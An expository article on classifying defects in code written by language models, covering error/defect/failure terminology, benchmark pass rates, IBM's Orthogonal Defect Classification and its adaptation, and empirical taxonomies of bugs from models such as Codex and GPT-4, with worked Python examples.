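# Defect classification for AI-written code and what it shows about systematic failure

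## Defects, failures and what a classification is for

Defect classification means sorting the flaws in software into categories so that engineers can describe them, work out why they arise and judge where to look for more. Engineers were classifying defects in human-written code long before language models could program. IBM's Orthogonal Defect Classification, a well-known scheme, dates from 1992. Language models now write a large share of new code, as Kadam observes in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), and researchers have begun to classify the defects in that code too.

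A short example comes from Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*. ChatGPT wrote the following Python function, shown here with different variable names, for an exercise in HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks:

```python
def common(first: list, second: list) -> list:
    """Return sorted unique common elements for two lists"""
    shared = list(set(first).intersection(set(second)))
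    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The docstring, the line in triple quotation marks, is the specification. The next line collects the elements that occur in both lists, and the one after sorts them. The last line turns the sorted list into a set, a Python collection that keeps no order, and back into a list. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the function returns [2, 3], which is correct. Given [6, 8, 1] as both lists, it returns [8, 1, 6], which is out of order.

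The standard Python interpreter stores a set in an internal table that starts with eight slots. It places each small whole number in the slot that matches the number's remainder when divided by the table's size. So 8 goes to slot 0, 1 to slot 1 and 6 to slot 6, and the list comes out in slot order. Whole numbers from 0 to 7 always happen to come out in ascending order, so a test whose common elements are all that small cannot expose the problem.

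The mistake here is the step at which the model wrote the second conversion to a set. The resulting defect is the last line of the code, which has to become `return shared`. The failure is the unsorted list that the function returns when it is run on certain numbers. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), a syllabus for professional software testers, teaches the same sequence, in which people make errors, errors produce defects, and defects may result in failures. The engineering association IEEE (2010), in a standard for classifying software anomalies, defines an error as "a human action that produces an incorrect result", which excludes models. A model's mistake happens inside a long computation, and researchers usually have to infer it from the defect.

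Some defects cause a failure every time the code runs. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the assistant GitHub Copilot updated a script from version 3.5.1 of the OpenSSL encryption library to 3.5.2 and replaced the download's checksum with an invalid one. The script would have fetched the correct file and then rejected it. Other defects, like the one in `common`, cause failures only on certain inputs, and ISTQB adds that some may never cause one. An example is a wrong line in a function that no other code calls.

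A result also counts as a failure only if it violates a requirement. If the docstring had left out the word "sorted", [8, 1, 6] would have been correct and the last line merely redundant.

### Prompts, agents and pass rates

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For `common`, the prompt supplied the function's first line and its docstring. The model uses that text to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks a token and appends it, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole program is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it. Many current models write out reasoning in the same way before they write the code.

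Generation alone does not execute the code, so it would not have found the list [8, 1, 6]. The software usually picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a correct function on one attempt and a defective one on the next. Those probabilities come from training, largely on public code, and *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) points out that this code contains bugs of its own.

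A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It receives a request, such as a bug report, and access to a repository, which is the collection of files that make up a project. At each step the model writes a command, such as one to open a file, search for a name, change some lines or run the tests. Software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. The result is a set of changes, often across several files. An agent that ran `common` on [6, 8, 1] would get the wrong output back and could fix the last line before anyone else read it. An agent can also fail in ways that a single answer to a prompt cannot, for instance by editing the wrong file or stopping before the work is complete.

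Researchers mostly measure both kinds of system with per-task benchmarks. Each task has a description, which serves as the prompt, and a suite of tests. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) follows a typical procedure in which the model gives one solution per task, and the task counts as a success only if the solution passes every test. The share of successes is the pass rate, or pass@1. A looser version, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes.

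The score can be wrong about a program in either direction. `common` passed its task because HumanEval's tests for it include no input that exposes the disorder. Liu and colleagues count an average of 9.6 tests per task in the benchmark, and some tasks have only one. Reasonable code can also fail because the task is poorly specified. Sharifloo and colleagues describe tasks that ask for an output file without naming its columns, although the tests accept only particular names.

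Even a faultless pass rate leaves out what went wrong in the tasks that failed. Take two invented models, A and B, and a benchmark of 100 tasks. Each model fails 20, with one defect behind each failure:

| Defect behind the failed task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong loop bound or unhandled edge case | 15 | 3 |
| Call to a function or package that does not exist | 2 | 14 |
| Unsuitable algorithm | 3 | 3 |
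| **Pass rate** | **80%** | **80%** |

A and B rank equally on a leaderboard, but they differ for anyone who has to use them. Checking that every imported package and called function exists would catch most of B's defects before the program ran. It would catch almost none of A's, which require tests with empty lists and extreme values. The repairs also differ. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a taxonomy of invented content in code, proposes asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the program without changing what it relies on. A debugger could fix a wrong bound this way, since the algorithm is real and only a number has to change, but not an import of a package that nobody ever wrote.

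Pass rates near the maximum also leave little room to tell strong systems apart. By September 2026 the leading system scored 97.00% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real repositories, according to Kadam. OpenAI had already stopped using the benchmark in February because its tasks had leaked into training data, a problem known as contamination.

### What a static analyser reports

Tests find defects by provoking failures, while a static analyser examines code without running it. The analyser typically parses the text into a tree of statements and expressions, follows values from one line to another, and compares the results with a list of suspect patterns. Each match produces a warning, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as an issue (usually a weakness) that a tool has identified.

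Suppose a program converts images by joining the word `convert` to a file name and running the result as an operating-system command. It works on every ordinary name, but a user who submits a file called `a.png; rm -r data` can make it delete a directory. This is operating-system command injection, number 78 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of security weaknesses, and many analysers warn of it. The defect is real although no test has failed. If the file name is instead a constant the programmer typed in, no user can do any harm, but a crude analyser gives the same warning. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) lists such warnings, about bugs that are possible in theory but never occur in practice, among the obstacles to using static analysis tools.

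Many other warnings concern long functions or unclear names, which can make code harder to maintain without changing what it does. An analyser can also miss a defect that tests would find. A type checker, a static analyser that detects mismatched kinds of data, reports no error in `common` because the function is declared to return a list and does return one.

A count of warnings therefore does not estimate the number of failures, and using it to count defects also requires care because engineers disagree about what makes a warning false. Under one definition, a warning is false if developers take no action on it. Under another, it is false if no developer believes it could lead to significant misbehaviour. The same output can look accurate or useless depending on the definition.

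### Describing, explaining, forecasting

The most modest use of a classification is to describe errors so that other people can compare them with their own. The IEEE standard gives each defect a list of attributes. One is type, with sample values such as data, interface, logic and syntax. Another is mode, which records whether something is wrong, missing or extra. The invalid OpenSSL checksum is an example of something wrong, and an absent check for empty input is an example of something missing. Tufano and colleagues give an example of something extra, quoting a developer who had to undo Copilot's unrequested alphabetical sorting of the options in a poll. Once every defect has a label, the shares of the categories form a defect profile, like the columns for models A and B. IEEE moved the standard to inactive status in 2020, but its vocabulary still shows what a description involves and where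 labellers may disagree. For example, one labeller could call the last line of `common` extra because the conversion is needless, while another could call it wrong because of the result.

A classification can also help to find causes, because fifteen defects of one kind suggest a common condition that would not be apparent in fifteen unsorted bug reports. For example, no model could have worked out the right value for the checksum from the files it was given, and the same is true of access tokens and many web addresses. Putting such invented values in one category suggests a remedy, such as supplying the value in the prompt or having someone check it. But defects in the same category can have different causes. A call to a function that does not exist may come from an old version of a library that did have it, or from confusion with a similar library, and those two conditions need different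 remedies.

The most demanding use of a classification is to forecast errors on work that the model has not yet done. Suppose a company wants to use model A or B with an in-house library that was in neither model's training data, and that this triples the failures from calls to nonexistent functions but leaves other failures unchanged. Model A would then fail 15 + 6 + 3 = 24 tasks in 100, and model B 3 + 42 + 3 = 48. Their pass rates, equal on the benchmark, would be 76% and 52%. The general method is to estimate, for each category, how many opportunities for that error the new work contains, multiply by how often the model errs at each opportunity, and add up the results. This assumes that the error rates carry over to the new work, and whether real categories forecast better than a plain pass rate needs to be tested by experiment.

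A classification scheme can describe defects well without explaining them. Description requires labels that different people assign in the same way. Explanation also requires categories that correspond to conditions someone could change. The label "wrong output" doesn't correspond to any such condition, even if people apply it consistently.

### What makes a failure systematic

Finding causes and making forecasts both depend on failures that recur for a reason. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines the term as a failure that consistently occurs under particular conditions. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry from a functional safety standard, links it to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something comparable.

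By either definition, `common` fails systematically on [6, 8, 1]. It returns the same wrong list every time, and will until somebody edits the last line. With words instead of numbers, the case is less clear-cut, because Python by default changes the order of strings in a set from one run to the next. The function then fails on some runs and succeeds on others, although the defect is the same.

None of this shows whether ChatGPT errs systematically. A program can fail in a regular way because of a slip that its author would not repeat. A model errs systematically if similar prompts keep producing the same kind of defect, and because it chooses tokens partly at random, this has to be measured as a rate. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model loses the order of a list whenever a task asks for elements that are both unique and sorted. They could write thirty new tasks of that kind, generate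 a hundred programs for each, and repeat this with the word "unique" removed. If 60% of the programs lost the order in the original version and 3% in the altered one, the suspicion would have good support. If the rates were similar, the defect in `common` would not be evidence that asking for both properties causes the error.

Reproducible failures and large defect categories are weak evidence of systematic failure. If a model is set to pick the most probable token every time, one prompt gives nearly the same program on each attempt. The failure is then reproducible, but it is still a single case, and Electropedia notes that not all reproducible failures are systematic. If 40% of a model's defects are labelled "algorithm", the reason may be that the label is broad, or that most of the tasks called for an algorithm.

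### Defects in AI systems themselves

The phrase "AI bugs" often refers to flaws in the software that trains and runs models, such as a training program that pairs images with the wrong labels or a server that cuts off the end of a long prompt. These flaws are in the system that produces code, whereas defects in model-written code are in the code itself. If a model writes a training program and gets a loop wrong, that is a defect in model-written code, even though the program is used to train models. A flaw in the system can also cause a defect in the code. If a server cuts the word "sorted" from a prompt and the model returns a function that does not sort, the function is defective by the standard of the original request, and the root cause is in the server.

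## How Orthogonal Defect Classification works and where it fits model-written code

Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) gives each defect several separate labels, the most important of which records the kind of correction that removed it. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) presented ODC as a middle way between statistical models and causal analysis. Statistical models forecast reliability by treating all defects as alike. In causal analysis, engineers discussed individual defects, which gave detailed explanations but took a lot of time. Labelling a defect by ODC took IBM's programmers four minutes at most, so a project could label all its defects and count the labels while work was still under way.

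### The labels

The programmer who fixes a defect chooses its type based on the fix. For example, changing a starting value from 1 to 0 corrects an Assignment defect, whatever failure the defect caused. Chillarege and colleagues preferred this to asking programmers at which stage a defect had entered the product, because programmers know what they have just changed but can only give opinions about a defect's history.

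The 1992 scheme has eight defect types. The lines of code below are invented examples, and the last column shows which part of the development process IBM traced each type to.

| Type | What the fix changes | A defective line | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability, which requires a formal design change | `def export(report): save_pdf(report)`, when customers also need spreadsheets | Design |
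| Interface | Communication with another component | `resize(image, height, width)`, when `resize` expects the width first | Low-level design |
| Checking | Validation of data before the program uses it | `mean = total / len(scores)`, with no check for an empty list | Low-level design or coding |
| Assignment | A few lines that set values | `errors = 1`, when the count should start at 0 | Coding |
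| Algorithm | A procedure or local data structure, without a design change | `median = scores[len(scores) // 2]`, when `scores` is not in order | Low-level design |
| Timing/serialization | Management of shared or real-time resources | `balance = balance - amount`, when two processes can run it at once | Low-level design |
| Build/package/merge | Library systems, version control or change management | `imagelib==1.4` in the list of required packages, when the code needs version 2.0 | Library tools |
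| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes | `# distance in miles`, above a line that computes kilometres | Publications |

A qualifier, similar to the "mode" in the IEEE standard, records whether the code was missing or incorrect. Later versions of ODC, such as the one in *Glossary and Definitions*, also allow the value "extraneous".

The trigger is the condition that exposed the defect. A missing check may do no harm until the system has to recover from a crash, or until a customer runs it on new hardware. In field data from IBM's MVS operating system, the most common trigger of defects that corrupted main storage was boundary conditions, such as a value at the edge of its permitted range. Timing triggered only 12.4% of these defects, although engineers working on the system commonly believed it triggered most of them. Chillarege and colleagues concluded that inspecting the code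 for boundary conditions would uncover many more of these defects than testing on a variety of hardware, at the same cost or less. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) shows, from two years of faults in a large operating system, that the mix of triggers also changes after release.

In the version of Orthogonal Defect Classification that AgileConnection describes, staff first record the activity under way, the trigger and the effect the defect would have on a customer. When the defect is closed, the person who supplied the fix adds the type, the qualifier and the source, which shows whether the code was written for the current release or earlier.

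The word "orthogonal" compares the labels to coordinates on perpendicular axes. The values within an attribute should exclude one another, so that each defect has only one type, and different attributes should record different things. The type relates to how a team developed the product, and the trigger to how well the team tested it. A single category called "crash under heavy load" would mix missing locks with slow algorithms, so nobody could count either one separately.

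The attributes don't have to be statistically unrelated, and unusual combinations can be informative. IBM reviewed the design of a product that interacted heavily with other products, but the reviewers found no Interface defects when considering its compatibility with them. Either the design was excellent or the review was poor. The review team turned out to lack experience across products, and IBM held a second review.

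### From the mix of types to a faulty stage

ODC's main inference depends on the order of work. A team designs a product before writing it, so most design defects should be found early, and Function defects should make up a smaller share of the defects found at each later stage. Assignment defects should peak when programmers test individual units, and Interface defects when they put the units together. Timing defects should become more common in system test, when the whole product runs. An analyst calculates each type's share of the defects found at one stage and compares it with the share that the same process normally produces. If one type is more common than normal, the analyst looks for a fault in the stage where that type usually originates.

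Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Types (ODC)*, a page on predicting software failures, gives historical counts that can serve as a baseline. The last column of this table adds an invented project in which testers have found 200 defects:

| Type | Design review | Testing | Invented project, testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 90 (24%) | 245 (10%) | 70 (35%) |
| Algorithm | 56 (15%) | 1,277 (52%) | 60 (30%) |
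| Interface | 57 (15%) | 361 (15%) | 30 (15%) |
| Checking | 26 (7%) | 269 (11%) | 16 (8%) |
| Assignment | 26 (7%) | 181 (7%) | 14 (7%) |
| Timing | 13 (3%) | 28 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
| Documentation | 107 (29%) | 12 (<1%) | 2 (1%) |
| Relationship | 0 (0%) | 91 (4%) | 6 (3%) |
| Total | 375 | 2,464 | 200 |

(Relationship, a type from later versions of ODC, covers faulty associations between procedures, data structures or objects.)

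At the historical rate, about 20 of 200 defects would be of type Function, and chance would rarely shift that count by more than 8 or 9. The project has 70. Its mix of defects looks more like what a design review finds than what a test finds. This suggests that the design still contains faults that earlier reviews missed, so the team should review the design again before running more tests.

A high share of Function defects can also result from unusually clean code. Shares have to add up to 100%, so a team with fewer Algorithm defects would have a higher share of Function defects even if its design was no worse than usual. To rule this out, the analyst also has to compare the number of Function defects with the number in products of similar size.

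The historical counts support only part of the expected pattern. The share of Function defects falls from 24% in design review to 16% in code inspection and 10% in testing. But the share of Assignment defects hardly changes, and Timing defects become rarer instead of more common as expected. The counts pool all kinds of testing, which would hide a peak in unit test.

IBM tried the inference on a software component with a difficult history. Chillarege and colleagues divided its development into four periods and classified samples of defects from each. In the last period, which roughly coincided with system test, the number of defects almost doubled and Function defects made up nearly half of the total. Since both the total and the share rose, the number of Function defects must have risen too, so clean code can't explain the larger share. The researchers concluded that the component needed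 a new design review more than heavier testing. They already knew about its troubles when they chose it, so although the counts agree with a known problem, the result doesn't show that they would have revealed an unknown one.

Results from other IBM products were mixed. In one, the shares of Function and Interface defects fell between high-level and low-level design while the share of Algorithm defects rose, as expected when reviewers turn to details. In another case, Interface defects were the most common type in both function test, which checks each capability of the product, and system test. Assignment defects, which code inspection or unit test should have caught, were still increasing.

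Analysts can also follow one defect type through several stages. Suppose the number of Function defects is unusually high at design inspection, low at function test, and high again at system test. The low number could have meant that the team had repaired the design, but the high number at system test makes that unlikely. Function test probably missed the defects, and Chillarege and colleagues recommend overhauling it. Analysts have to judge what counts as high or low from experience with the process in question.

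### Root-cause analysis on human projects

ODC can lead engineers to a development stage, but they still have to find the root cause, meaning the condition whose removal would have prevented the defect. IBM had a procedure for this, the Defect Prevention Process, which Mays and colleagues described in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1990. Developers meet to discuss what caused each defect and suggest ways to prevent others like it. An action team carries out the suggestions, and developers meet at the start of each stage to review the errors typical of it. *Effective Defect Prevention Approach in Software Process for Achieving Better Quality Levels* (Suma, 2010) likewise defines defect prevention as identifying defects and their root causes, then acting to stop them from recurring.

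Suppose a team has recorded 120 missing checks and draws 20 of them at random. In 12 of the 20, the program crashed because a search function had returned an empty list. Knowing that a programmer forgot the check each time suggests no remedy, so the team asks what allowed the omission. It may discover that the search function's description never mentions empty results. The team can then correct the description, add the case to the checklist for code inspections, and count such defects in the next release. If the number doesn't fall, the incomplete description was probably not the main cause.

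A large project has too many defects to discuss each one this way. Chillarege and colleagues saw ODC as a low-effort method of finding the groups of defects most worth a meeting.

### Beizer's taxonomy and IEEE 1044

Boris Beizer's *Software Testing Techniques* (2nd edition, 1990) classifies bugs in a numbered tree. Its main branches include requirements, structure, data and integration, and each divides further. Structural bugs, for example, split into control-flow bugs and processing bugs. The tree allows much finer distinctions than the eight types in Orthogonal Defect Classification. But each defect has only one place in the tree, so the tree doesn't record a defect's fix separately from what exposed it.

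IEEE 1044, the standard for software anomalies, is closer to ODC because it also classifies defects by several attributes. One is the activity during which the defect entered the product, which Chillarege and colleagues didn't want to ask programmers to identify. IEEE 1044 provides a vocabulary and leaves the analysis to its users, whereas IBM chose the ODC types to support inferences about development stages. The standard's sample types include syntax, which has no counterpart in ODC.

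### A model-written defect in ODC terms

Gao and colleagues reproduce a function that GPT-3.5 wrote for a HumanEval task. This is a shorter version with the same behaviour:

```python
def check_dict_case(table):
    if len(table) == 0:
        return False
    names = list(table.keys())
    if names[0].islower():
        return all(name.islower() for name in names)
    return all(name.isupper() for name in names)
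```

The function receives a dictionary, a Python collection in which each value has a key. It should return True if all the keys are lower-case strings or all are upper-case strings, and False otherwise. For `{8: "banana"}` the right answer is False, because 8 is not a string. The program crashes instead, since numbers have no `islower` operation. One additional line after the fourth would repair it:

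```python
    if not all(isinstance(name, str) for name in names): return False
```

If a test with this input exposed the defect, its ODC labels would be:

| Attribute | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Unit test | The test runs a single function |
| Trigger | The test case with a number as a key | In unit test, ODC treats the test case itself as the trigger |
| Impact | Reliability | A customer would experience a crash |
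| Target | Code | The fix changes the program and not, say, its design document |
| Type | Checking | The fix validates data before the program uses it |
| Qualifier | Missing | There was no such check |
| Source | New code | The model wrote the function for this task |

Gao and colleagues classify this bug differently, as ODC's Algorithm type. They sort bugs by how they appear in the code, count this one as a semantic bug, and match all semantic bugs to Algorithm. Under the 1992 rules, the type depends on the correction, so this bug doesn't fit Algorithm, because inserting one check doesn't re-implement the algorithm.

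### What changes when a model writes the code

The individual labels fit `check_dict_case` well enough, but the inference from types to stages is harder to apply to model-written code. It works on human projects because a team produces a design, reviews it and only then writes the code. A model may write out a plan as part of its reasoning, but the code often follows within seconds, and nobody inspects the plan in between to count its defects. If a model-written program can't export spreadsheets, the defect type is Function whether the user forgot to ask for the feature, the plan left it out, or the code departed from the plan.

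Chillarege and colleagues thought the defect types would stay the same across different processes, but that each organisation would have to establish which stage a type comes from and what mix of types is normal. For model-written code, the stages could be writing the request, generating the code, running the tests and human review. Someone would need to collect counts from many such projects before they could infer anything about a stage from an unusual share of Function defects. Gao and colleagues use the ODC types to organise a survey, and *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses them to generate varied bugs for models to fix. Neither tries to trace the types back to stages.

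Triggers transfer more easily, because they concern the tests and don't depend on who wrote the code. HumanEval's tests, for example, lacked the trigger for the sorting defect in `common`. An engineer could find this gap by comparing the triggers of failures in use with those in the test suite, as IBM did when it looked for gaps in its system tests.

### Repairs that rewrite the program

The ODC type depends on the fix, and a model may fix a function by rewriting it. Someone who regenerates `check_dict_case` could get a working version in which nearly every line is different. A labeller comparing the two versions might well choose Algorithm, although the original lacked only one check.

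*Precise Debugging Benchmark* measures how much code models change beyond what a bug fix requires. It used language models to insert bugs into working programs, kept the bugs that made tests fail, and told nine models to repair them with minimal edits. Precision is roughly the share of changed lines that the repair needed, with a small allowance for longer fixes. GPT-5.1-Codex's repaired programs passed the tests in 76.1% of cases, but its precision was only 39.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same pass rate and a precision of 71.8%. Among newer models tested on bugs that span several lines, precision was 60.9% for GPT-5.5 and 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

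Complete rewrites are less common than these figures might suggest. In a sample of successful repairs that contained unnecessary edits, the researchers classed 7.8% of the edits as full regeneration and 66.8% as changes to blocks of code that were already correct. Another 9.8% added redundant checks, and a labeller who relied on such edits would record Checking defects that never existed.

One solution is to ignore the model's repair and classify the smallest set of changes that would make the program correct. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* can do this because its creators know which lines they altered. When a defect arose naturally, the labeller has to find the smallest correction, and there may be more than one. For example, a program that divides by the length of an empty list could check the length first, or the component that calls it could stop sending empty lists. Each repair might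 take one line, but the labeller could reasonably classify the first as Checking and the second as Interface.

### Compilation errors and the case for a common scheme

A compiler translates a program into a form the computer can run, and rejects programs that break the rules of the language. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, examined 86,726 model-written programs in C, C++, Java and Rust that had either failed to compile or crashed. Of these, 52,669 failed to compile, including 23,416 in Rust, which has especially strict rules. The researchers decided against ODC, arguing that its types are too coarse and that it was made for human software, in which programmers usually correct compilation errors before anyone else sees them. An ODC type can describe the cause of a compilation error, such as an undeclared variable, but ODC has no separate category for compilation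 errors. The researchers therefore adapted two more detailed taxonomies, one for compilation errors and one for crashes.

Their objection about compilation errors is easy to answer, because ODC already records how a defect shows itself separately from its type. If the fix for a compilation failure declares a variable, a researcher could record "compilation" as the activity that exposed the defect and Assignment as its type. The objection about detail is stronger. Rust, for example, has rules about which part of a program owns a piece of data at a given moment. No ODC type obviously covers violations of these rules, and a programmer who wanted to prevent such violations would need them counted separately.

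How much compilation errors matter also depends on how people use the model. In this study, the models wrote whole programs for contest problems and at most received an error report afterwards. A coding agent that runs the compiler can correct many of these errors before it submits its code.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) argue for a common scheme in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*. They compare human-written and model-written functions in Python, Java and C, using a different static analyser for each language. Each analyser has its own names for warnings, so the raw counts can't be compared. They therefore translate the warnings into ODC types, which lets them compare human code with model code and one language with another. A taxonomy built only from model errors might have no category for defects typical of people.

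This advantage depends on everyone applying the types the same way, and so far researchers haven't. Gao and colleagues assign errors in using libraries to Interface. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* drops Interface and puts invalid library calls under Build/package/merge, which Gao and colleagues use for syntax errors. Gao and colleagues class an example of a function that calls itself endlessly as a memory bug, which they match to Assignment, while *Precise Debugging Benchmark* lists endless recursion under Algorithm. It also lists variable shadowing, in which one variable hides another of the same name, under both Assignment and Checking, although the types are supposed to exclude one another.

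Differences between published ODC profiles from different studies could therefore reflect the labelling rules more than who or what wrote the code. Comparisons within one study are safer because the same rules apply to human-written and model-written code, at least within one programming language. For broader comparisons, researchers could publish a detailed category and an ODC type for each defect, along with the rule that connects them. Readers who disagree with a rule could then regroup the defects.

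ODC needed adapting to new settings before language models began writing code. Freimut, Denger and Ketterer (2005) found ODC and similar schemes difficult to apply to embedded software, the kind built into devices.

### AIODC

*A Defect Classification Framework for AI-Based Software Systems (AI-ODC)* (Alannsary, 2025) extends Orthogonal Defect Classification to AI systems. The extended scheme, AIODC, adds an attribute with the values Data, Learning, Thinking and Not Related. Mislabelled training examples are a Data defect, unstable training is a Learning defect, and a wrong decision threshold is a Thinking defect. AIODC also adds "Catastrophic" to the severity levels and replaces IBM's categories of customer impact with qualities relevant to AI. Alannsary tried it on 42 defects from Keras, a library for building neural networks, and found that Learning defects were the most common.

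AIODC classifies flaws in AI systems, not in the code those systems write. It would classify the missing check in `check_dict_case` as Not Related because the function does no learning or inference, even though a language model wrote it.

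## Taxonomies built from the errors of language models

Most researchers who study model-written code have built their list of defect types while examining the defects, a method known as open coding, rather than starting with a fixed list as in Orthogonal Defect Classification. Typically, two people read the same faulty programs separately and describe each flaw in their own words. They then compare notes, merge descriptions that mean the same thing, and apply the resulting categories to the next batch, changing the list when a defect doesn't fit.

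Open coding can turn up kinds of error that nobody expected. But the resulting list of errors depends on which models wrote the code, what tasks they were given and how the researchers found the defects. The earliest lists came from benchmarks and from models that are now several generations old, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### Ten patterns in code from Codex, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder

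Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, studied Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first GitHub Copilot, and two open models, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder. Each model had written ten versions of 230 Python functions from CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from real open-source projects. The prompt consisted of the function's first line and its docstring. The researchers left out functions that rely on other code in the same project, because even a human programmer would struggle to write those from a docstring. Of the remaining programs, 1,997 failed their tests. The researchers examined a random sample of 333, balanced across the three models, and sorted the bugs into ten patterns:

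| Pattern | Meaning | Example | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The code does something other than what the prompt asks | Asked to write a number using a given alphabet as digits, the function returns a single character | 20.8% |
| Missing Corner Case | The code works except in certain cases | A test for the local computer recognises `localhost` but not the machine's own name | 15.3% |
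| Silly Mistake | The code contains pointless steps | Both branches of an `if` statement are the same | 9.6% |
| Hallucinated Object | The code uses something that nobody has defined | A call to a function that doesn't exist | 9.6% |
| Incomplete Generation | The code is empty or stops partway | A function that ends after a `print` statement | 9.6% |
| Wrong Attribute | The code asks an object for a property it doesn't have | `parser.flags`, when a parser has no `flags` | 8.6% |
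| Non-Prompted Consideration | The code adds an unrequested step that causes an error | Sorting a list that should keep its order | 8.1% |
| Prompt-biased Code | The code follows an example or phrase in the prompt too closely | A function that works only for inputs as long as the example | 6.5% |
| Syntax Error | The code breaks the grammar of the language | A missing closing bracket | 6.1% |
| Wrong Input Type | The code gives a suitable function the wrong kind of data | Asking for the minimum of a list of classes | 5.9% |

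The percentages add up to 100% even though 38% of the programs have more than one label, so they must be shares of labels rather than of programs. The 333 programs had about 490 labels, so Misinterpretation applied to roughly 31% of programs.

Several of the patterns have no obvious counterpart in human programming. For example, one docstring asked for a function that takes the corners of a polygon and returns each corner together with its two neighbours. It used a polygon with four corners as an illustration. Codex wrote the following function, shown here with shorter names:

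```python
def triples(p):
    return [(p[-1], p[0], p[1]), (p[0], p[1], p[2]),
            (p[1], p[2], p[3]), (p[2], p[3], p[0])]
```

The function is correct for any four corners. It crashes on a triangle because `p[3]` doesn't exist. For a pentagon, it returns four groups instead of five, and the last one wrongly treats the first corner as a neighbour of the fourth. A person would probably have recognised the four corners as an example and written a loop. Tambon and colleagues call this kind of error Prompt-biased Code.

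Non-Prompted Consideration is another error that people rarely make. A prompt asked only for a parser's command-line flags, separated by spaces, but Codex wrote a function that sorted the flags alphabetically before joining them.

In one case of Hallucinated Object, Codex had to convert a list of file paths into search patterns. Its function just called `find_path_to_glob` on each path, but no such function existed. Tambon and colleagues noticed that when models couldn't solve a problem, they often called a nonexistent helper function as if it already did the work, usually giving it a name made of words from the prompt. Programmers also call helper functions before writing them, but they write them afterward.

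Incomplete Generation can occur when a model reaches its length limit or produces the end marker too early. Silly Mistakes are harder to interpret because some, such as identical branches in an `if` statement, may be harmless. The label therefore doesn't always explain why a program failed its tests.

Tambon and colleagues did not label any human-written code. They judged some bug patterns unusual for human programmers partly because a code editor would flag an undefined function while the programmer was still typing. They also surveyed people who use or study code models, sending 382 emails and posting on Reddit, and got 34 replies. Respondents said they saw missing corner cases fairly often (an average of 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 5) and syntax errors rarely (2.03). They thought Misinterpretation and Missing Corner Case were the patterns most like human mistakes.

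The respondents' answers correlated moderately (0.47) with how often each pattern appeared in Codex's code. With only ten patterns, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in six. The survey supports the claim that users recognise the patterns, but it's weak evidence about how common each one is.

A label can also reflect a fault in the task. In one task, a line break in the docstring made it unclear whether the function should turn text into bytes or bytes into text, and as many as 72% of the labels for that task were Missing Corner Case.

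### Meaning, location and symptom

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, examined 557 wrong answers to HumanEval tasks from InCoder (144), SantaCoder (139), CodeGen (110), StarCoder (104), GPT-3.5 (42) and GPT-4 (18). They gave each error one of 13 labels for what was wrong with the logic, such as "missing condition" and "undefined name", and one of 14 for where it was in the code, such as "if error" and "incorrect function arguments".

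One task is to count the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I". GPT-4's program checked for the letter instead, so it would also count a sentence beginning with "It". Wang and colleagues call this a constant value error, because the program should have looked for "I" followed by a space. Such errors can occur in a condition, an assignment or a function call. A wrong function argument can come from a wrong constant, a wrong calculation or the wrong variable. Knowing the location therefore helps a repair tool find the error but doesn't determine the fix.

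Missing or incorrect blocks of code made up more than 40% of the location labels, so many repairs required more than changing a number or a name. For each of the four weaker models, between 7% and 25% of wrong answers were meaningless code, such as a function containing only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote no such functions. But GPT-4 gave only 18 wrong answers, so each one accounts for more than five percentage points of its error profile.

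Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, classified bugs first by symptom. They collected 5,072 bugs from seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, and a revised version published in 2026 covers nine. The models were tested on the short exercises of the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ benchmarks and on APPS+, which includes difficult competition problems. A script used the Python interpreter's output to sort the bugs into three groups. Programs that Python couldn't parse had syntax bugs, programs that started and then crashed had runtime bugs, and programs that finished with a wrong answer had functional bugs. Software engineers then divided these groups into 12 narrower types. Functional bugs were the largest group, and most of them were classed as "misunderstanding and logic error".

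The script recorded only the earliest symptom, so a crash would hide any errors in the program's logic. If a new model's programs crash less often than an older model's, more of them will run to the end and give wrong answers, so the new model may appear to make more functional errors even if its logic is no worse.

The choice of tasks also affected the results. Dou and colleagues built another benchmark from 140 functions in GitHub projects created in 2024. GPT-4's programs had runtime bugs on 0.6% of HumanEval+ tasks but on 12.9% of the new functions. Llama 3's rates were 3.7% and 37.9%. The new functions take more varied inputs, such as multidimensional arrays, and the generated code often got the dimensions wrong.

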